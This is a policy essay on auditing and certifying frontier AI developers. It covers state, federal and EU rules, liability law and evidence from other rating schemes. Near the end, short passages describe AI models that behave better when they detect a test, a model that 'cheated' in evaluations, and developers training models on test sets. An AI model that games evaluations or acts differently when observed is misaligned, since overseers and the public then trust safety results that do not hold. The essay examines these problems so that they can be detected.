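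Unlike the Illinois audit, the audit in the federal draft would cover whether the developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore pass the Illinois audit but fail the federal one. The assessor's licence is much more important under the federal draft, because judging adequacy takes expertise and gives the assessor more room to be lenient. The IVO would also have access to personnel, which isn't guaranteed in Illinois.

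The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if the state has designated that law as equivalent and it requires outside audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Other states have also taken up the idea of IVOs. TechNet told the Assembly committee about a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and complained that developers could face several incompatible definitions of good practice. That would be a nuisance for companies, though a single thorough report could probably satisfy most of the definitions if the states agreed to accept one another's auditors.

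The EU relies on a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, its main law on AI. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Because there are so few evaluators, developers could use the second exception often. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The outside evaluations cover only models, so nobody outside the company has to audit whether it keeps its other promises. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act.

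### Who checks the assessors

In Illinois, nobody approves the auditor in advance. If Larkfield hired an incompetent one, the attorney general could argue that Larkfield had not been properly audited, but the Act contains no penalty for the auditor. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", a term that has a settled meaning in financial auditing but little meaning yet for AI.

California has more control. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, missing records and poor cybersecurity. Under AB 1405, the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. Complaints about accountants go to the state's accountancy board, which already licenses them. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version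 of the registry to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year.

Complaints are a poor way to discover lenient audits, because the companies that get them won't complain. Somebody has to reopen finished audits and check them. In the United States, accounting firms used to do this for each other. Around the start of 2002, a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte completed a review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose own inspectors were to visit the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

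Peer inspection works better when the peers don't compete for the same clients. In Europe, each country supervises the firms that certify its medical devices, but officials from other countries and the European Commission join the inspections. AI could have a similar system. If California designated an independent verification organization, inspectors from Illinois or Britain's AI Security Institute could recheck a sample of its files, and they would have no reason to protect it or take its clients.

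When very few assessors are qualified, a regulator will also find it hard to suspend one. If three firms are qualified to audit frontier developers and the state suspends the largest, its clients may be unable to get the audits the law requires. The firm knows this, so milder penalties would be more believable, such as banning it from taking new clients for a year or requiring it to pay for a second team to repeat its next audit.

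### When the result is wrong

#### A developer sues over a bad grade

If a non-profit gave an AI developer a D for security and the developer sued for defamation in the United States, the developer would probably lose, because nobody can prove that a D should have been a C. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provably false before a publisher is liable for it. The Court also held that calling a statement an opinion doesn't protect it if it implies a false fact.

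A federal appeals court considered whether a rating agency was liable for an unsolicited credit opinion in *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999). The school district had hired two other agencies to rate its bonds. On the day of the sale, Moody's published an article that called the district's outlook negative and mentioned "ongoing financial pressures". The district had to offer investors better terms, and it sued Moody's. The court ruled for Moody's because both statements were too vague to be proved false.

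The claim "Larkfield never tested its model for biological risks" is different, because it is either true or false. A prominent company would usually still have to show that the grader knew the claim was false or seriously doubted that it was true. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a loudspeaker maker sued Consumer Reports for writing that the sound of instruments tended to "wander about the room". The trial judge found that the sound had moved along the wall. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine anyway, because an inaccurate description didn't prove that the reviewer had lied.

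English law is harder on graders because the publisher normally has to prove that a factual claim is true. A publisher can use the defence of honest opinion only if the publication indicates what the opinion is based on. A grader is much safer in both countries if it prints its evidence next to each grade and lets the company correct errors before publication.

#### Somebody relies on a good grade

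An assessor has more to fear from a pass it should not have given. Its client can sue for breach of contract but may have been happy with the pass, while the people harmed by it usually have no contract with the assessor.

American courts have long worried about letting everyone who relies on an audit sue the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had carelessly approved the accounts of an insolvent company, and a lender that relied on those accounts lost its money. New York's highest court allowed a fraud claim but rejected the negligence claim, because one mistake could otherwise expose an accountant to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), but let people sue over a negligent misstatement if the auditor had meant them to rely on it.

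Courts treat claims for physical injury more generously. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped on her kitchen floor and was hurt. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher, which had endorsed the shoes to help sell them and, she alleged, had not tested them properly.

A parent who chose Larkfield's chatbot because of a child-safety seal could make much the same argument. If Larkfield's certified model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have a harder case. It never bought the model and may never have heard of the certificate, so it couldn't claim to have relied on the certificate. It would have to persuade a court that the assessor had taken on a duty to protect outsiders, and that the bad assessment made the attack more likely. Nearly all victims of the catastrophic risks that most frontier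 audits address would be in the hospital's position.

#### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The best-known test of a certifier's liability to people who didn't hire it began with a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV made eight announced visits in about ten years and didn't test the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived.

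By the time French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. PIP was bankrupt and its insurance covered only harm in France, so women in several countries sued TÜV. TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it too.

The courts disagreed for years:

- The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to do whatever was necessary to find out. The court left it to each country to decide whether patients could claim damages.
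- Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim in 2017. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it held that a certifier can owe patients damages if it neglects its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court.
- In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed this in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris appeals court then found TÜV negligent in 2021. Arguments about which women could claim, and how much, continued after that.

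The French dispute was largely about whether TÜV should have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. An AI auditor could face a similar question about computing power. If Larkfield's chips had run for longer than its listed models required and the auditor never asked why, the auditor might have trouble arguing that it was a victim of Larkfield's deception.

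The women had to wait more than ten years for clear answers, partly because European law hadn't spelled out what a certifier had to do. The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. A law on AI audits could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing a few minimum duties from the start, such as random checks and a written follow-up to every warning sign.

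The law should probably also limit how much an assessor can owe for ordinary negligence. An assessor that earns $3 million from an audit can't pay for a $1 billion accident, and if it might have to, the few qualified firms may refuse the work. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes its client for ordinary negligence at €16 million. The law could cap liability at ten times the fee, require insurance up to that amount, and set no cap for fraud or gross negligence. Larkfield's auditor would then have $30 million at stake on a $3 million contract, which is enough to give its insurer a reason to care how well it works.

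### Should a certificate shield the developer?

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the 2025 bill SB 813, argued that protection from lawsuits would give developers a business reason to accept outside scrutiny, and that private certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature. Academics who supported the bill also stressed how quickly AI changes. These arguments have some merit, because a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and a negligence case tried years after an accident is a slow and unpredictable way for them to learn how much care is enough.

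Consumer lawyers replied that courts can already take good practice into account. A developer that met a certifier's demanding standards can say so in its defence, and a jury will probably be impressed. A liability shield therefore makes the most difference when the standards are poor. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a taxi company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the original bill would have kept the family from recovering damages from either the taxi company or the software's developer. It would also have given the taxi company a reason not to investigate, since the company would lose its protection only for intentional misconduct.

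A liability shield can remove a developer's financial incentive to invest in safety. For example, a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. A better monitoring system would cost $4 million a year and cut damages to $3 million, so Larkfield buys it and saves $3 million overall. With a complete shield, Larkfield would pay no damages either way, so buying the system would only add $4 million in expenses. A partial shield can also change the decision. If a presumption of due care defeated half of all claims, the system would reduce damages by only $3.5 million, less than it costs, and Larkfield wouldn't buy it.

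A certifier that insists on the monitoring system costs Larkfield $4 million more than one that doesn't, and both sell the same protection. Assessors who depend on their clients often have an incentive to be lenient, but here the incentive is much larger.

American law does give the makers of some medical devices strong protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device that has gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. The court noted that the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Devices cleared through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours on average, don't receive the same protection. If a legislature wants to protect AI developers from lawsuits, the full approval process is a better model than the first version of SB 813,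 because a public agency does the review and the manufacturer can't choose another reviewer.

Developers have good reason to worry about Cooley's warning that an audit report can become evidence in an investigation or a lawsuit. A company might then choose a narrow audit so that nobody writes down its worst problems. In American courts, an injured person generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent. A law could extend this rule to repairs that a developer makes promptly after an audit. Larkfield could then fix a broken monitor without its opponents using the repair to prove negligence, and anyone already harmed by the monitor's failure could still sue.

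## Checking whether ratings and certificates change behaviour

A law can make Larkfield, the imaginary developer, hire an auditor without making its models any safer. Anyone who claims that a rating or certificate works has to establish three things:

1. The results track real safety. Companies with good grades should have fewer serious incidents afterwards than companies with bad ones.
2. Somebody acts on the results. Customers switch, insurers change their prices, or managers fix what the assessor found.
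3. The companies improve because of the scheme. Showing this takes a comparison with similar companies that nobody assessed. If Larkfield's incidents halve after its first audit and an unaudited rival's halve too, the audit probably had little to do with it.

No frontier AI scheme has established all three, and few schemes in other industries have.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving every restaurant it inspected a card with its grade, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants post the card in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants before and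 after the change.

Before hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. When restaurants had to post their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant.

Compulsory posting raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points out of 100. The raw average rose from about 75 to 90, but the county had also changed its scoring rules, and one of those changes alone added about eight points.

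Higher scores might just mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. They estimated that the grades had reduced admissions by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials and commentators often cited the 20% figure in the debates.

Later research casts doubt on the figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more years of data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by one egg ranch, had hit Southern California a few years before restaurant grade cards were introduced and was already fading when grading began. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.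 When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found about the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

In a reply the same year, Jin and Leslie maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That explanation seems unlikely, because Orange County's rate fell twice as far as Los Angeles's.

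The re-analysis doesn't prove that grades did nothing for health either, so whether fewer people fell ill is unknown. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores, so Los Angeles is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade and that businesses then work to get a better one.

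Restaurant grades in other cities were less informative. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a good score didn't meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later.

Britain has better evidence that its ratings track safety. Its Food Standards Agency compared more than 37,000 food samples with the hygiene rating each business had before the sample was taken. This order matters because a contaminated sample can trigger a new inspection, which might lower the rating. *As clean as they look?*, by Fleetwood, Rahman and colleagues, reports that ratings and contamination were associated. According to the Food Standards Agency, businesses rated 2 or below on its scale of 0 to 5 are twice as likely as better-rated ones to be linked to a food-poisoning outbreak. This supports the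 accuracy of the ratings, but it doesn't show that publishing them made food safer.

### Hospitals, chemical plants and privacy seals

American hospitals can qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, either by paying a private body such as the Joint Commission to accredit them or by having a state agency inspect them for free. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection, using records of more than four million patients.

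At accredited hospitals, 10.2% of patients admitted for common medical conditions died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at other hospitals. The difference did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical conditions (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but their patients rated their experience slightly worse.

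This is weak support for paying a private accreditor, but it isn't evidence that inspection is useless, because inspectors visited both groups. A private certificate for AI safety might likewise add very little if every frontier developer already had to pass a competent government audit.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did worse. The American industry association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association had no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the US government's inventory of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were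 more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

The programme may not have caused the slower improvement, since companies that join for their reputation may differ in other ways. But a customer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been wrong. The association later required outside certification.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and relied largely on the sites' own descriptions of their practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) checked sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested them for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with the seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Careless sites had more to gain from a seal than famous shops that customers already trusted, and TRUSTe's checks weren't strict enough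 to keep the careless sites out.

SiteAdvisor's tests covered more than privacy, so some of those sites might have met TRUSTe's standard. However, in 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

### What separated the better schemes

The schemes differ most obviously in whether a bad performer could avoid being rated. Los Angeles inspected every restaurant, and IIHS, the American crash-test body, rates cars without asking their makers. Responsible Care and TRUSTe were voluntary, and neither checked applicants well enough to keep out the worst performers. A voluntary scheme can still be useful if its test is hard to cheat, because careless companies then gain nothing by applying.

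The result also has to reach someone who can use it. Customers in Los Angeles saw the card just before deciding where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a similar effect in San Francisco, where putting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. After a prominent warning was added for the worst restaurants, interest fell by a further 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to earn a second warning. An audit summary that is hard to find on a developer's website would probably have no such effect.

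Accurate results may also need a penalty behind them, like the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off a polluting plant's electricity.

### How AI companies respond to outside findings

The best evidence on whether frontier developers act on outside findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

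The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and looked for a specific and proportionate public response to each. To count, the company had to document a concrete step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly credit the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

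The study shows that outsiders can confirm a proper response to only about one significant finding in seven. Companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86%, because the study counts a developer as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings without a documented response, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant risks. They had also had little time to respond to findings from August 2026. On the other hand, a company could credit an evaluator for a fix it had already planned, so the evaluators may not have caused all 25 documented responses.

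Companies could make this much easier to check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and by when, and then publish progress reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company send its assessor a record of each correction and that the assessor then retest. If Larkfield patched a filter that had let through instructions for a nerve agent, the assessor would repeat the original attack, try some variations, and ask harmless chemistry questions to see whether the patch had broken anything else.

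Even a successful retest wouldn't show that the results reflect real safety. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Comparing assessments is a start, though tests of models and grades for companies don't always agree. They agree about xAI, which got an F in the AI Safety Index and whose Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's test runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

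### Whether AI scores have risen

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, so easier questions can't explain the rise. The index's 2024 paper reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators during the scoring process. The index almost certainly caused much of that disclosure, since companies published the information in answer to its questions, but this doesn't show whether any of them became more careful as a result.

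The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM changed the indicators for the first time and made several stricter, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't on the same scale. It also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 50. Some companies may have become more secretive, but they also cooperated less with the researchers. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores don't show how much each of these causes contributed, and nothing suggests that the index made companies less open.

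The average AI Safety Index score for the eight companies included in both of the last two editions fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.39 in July 2026. Only Meta's score rose. The Future of Life Institute also changed the indicators and the panel, so the drop is weak evidence that companies became less careful.

A better test of the index's influence is whether companies followed its advice. In December the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make the danger thresholds in their frameworks measurable. In July it gave all three much the same advice again. It had also told DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish a framework, and neither did. Meta followed the suggestion to answer the survey, but that took little effort. Meta's more detailed framework was a bigger change, but American and European compliance deadlines were approaching at the time and are at least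 as likely to have caused it.

Survey participation hasn't grown, with five companies responding in both July and December. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the five December responses a "win for transparency". The index did cause companies to produce these answers, because they wrote them for the survey.

SaferAI's ratings changed more. In October 2024 Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score for risk management, but by July 2025 Meta had overtaken it, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Between the two ratings, Meta published its first safety framework. It had promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, before SaferAI's first rating, so the rating was probably not the main reason Meta published it.

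### How developers could game a scheme

The cheapest way to raise a grade without changing behaviour is to improve the paperwork. Suppose a developer pays a consultant $50,000 to rewrite its safety framework to mention every criterion a grader uses. Its grade goes up, although no engineer does anything differently. The December edition of the AI Safety Index listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Many of the suggestions were worthwhile, but a company that wants a better grade cheaply will start with the ones that need only a new document. An assessor can discourage this by giving little credit for a policy until there is evidence that staff have used it, such as a release that the company delayed under the policy.

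A developer can also time its disclosures. The index's last two editions stopped collecting evidence on 8 November and 3 June. If Larkfield can guess the next cut-off, it can announce a generous whistleblower policy the week before and hold back an embarrassing incident report until the week after. There is no evidence that a company has done this, but New York restaurants have had a similar opportunity. *Fudging the Nudge* points out that the city's rules let them predict roughly when inspectors would return, so they could clean up temporarily, and recommends more random timing. An AI grader could choose a past date at random as its cut-off, and correct a grade when a company withdraws a policy.

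Training a model on the test is harder for outsiders to detect. In an invented example, Larkfield's model refuses 80% of the dangerous requests in a public test. Larkfield trains it on those requests and similar ones, and the score rises to 97%. On requests that are new to Larkfield, the model refuses 83%. The published score has risen by 17 points, but real safety has improved by only 3. A grader that keeps a second, secret set of equally hard requests can measure the gap and publish both figures.

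Models can also behave better when they detect a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and clean their exhaust properly only during them. An AI developer could cause similar behaviour unintentionally, because training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations might teach a model to distinguish tests from real use. Comparing test results with a sample of real use would help reveal the discrepancy.

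### Checks that work on any scheme

Readers can start judging a rating or certificate by looking at the public record of failures. If no applicant has failed, the scheme may be lenient, as San Diego's nearly universal As suggest. But a strict scheme can also have few failures, because weak companies stay away or fix their problems before the final decision. The assessor should therefore publish how many applicants failed at the first attempt, how many withdrew, and how many certificates it later revoked.

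The next check is whether developers with higher grades have fewer incidents. The incidents must occur after the grade is given, and the data should preferably come from a source other than the company, since relying on companies' own reports would make the honest ones look more dangerous. Serious accidents at frontier developers are too rare to compare, but smaller failures that outsiders can count, such as safeguards that researchers bypass, would give an earlier answer.

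A second team can also repeat part of the assessment without knowing the first result. High agreement is weaker evidence of reliability if nearly everything passes. If two teams each passed 90% of Larkfield's controls at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). It is more informative to know how often the second team also failed the controls that the first team failed, which would happen only 10% of the time by chance.

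When certification is voluntary, it helps to know the applicants' earlier safety records. If certified developers had fewer incidents than others before they applied, the certificate may identify careful companies without having made them careful. That is still useful to customers, but it doesn't justify a subsidy or a law on the grounds that certification improves safety.

It is hard to tell whether audits cause improvement when there are so few companies, but an auditor could run an experiment inside one. Suppose Larkfield has 100 similar controls. The auditor picks 50 at random, examines them and reports the faults. A year later a different team checks all 100, and finds that 4 of the audited controls don't work, against 12 of the others. If the audit had no effect, a difference at least this large in favour of the audited controls would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

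The experiment could still mislead. Larkfield's staff might have neglected the 50 unexamined controls, which would exaggerate the benefit, or applied the lessons to all 100, which would hide it. Checking a sample from each group at the start would show which had happened. The experiment should exclude controls that guard against a catastrophe, because the auditor ought to examine all of those every year.
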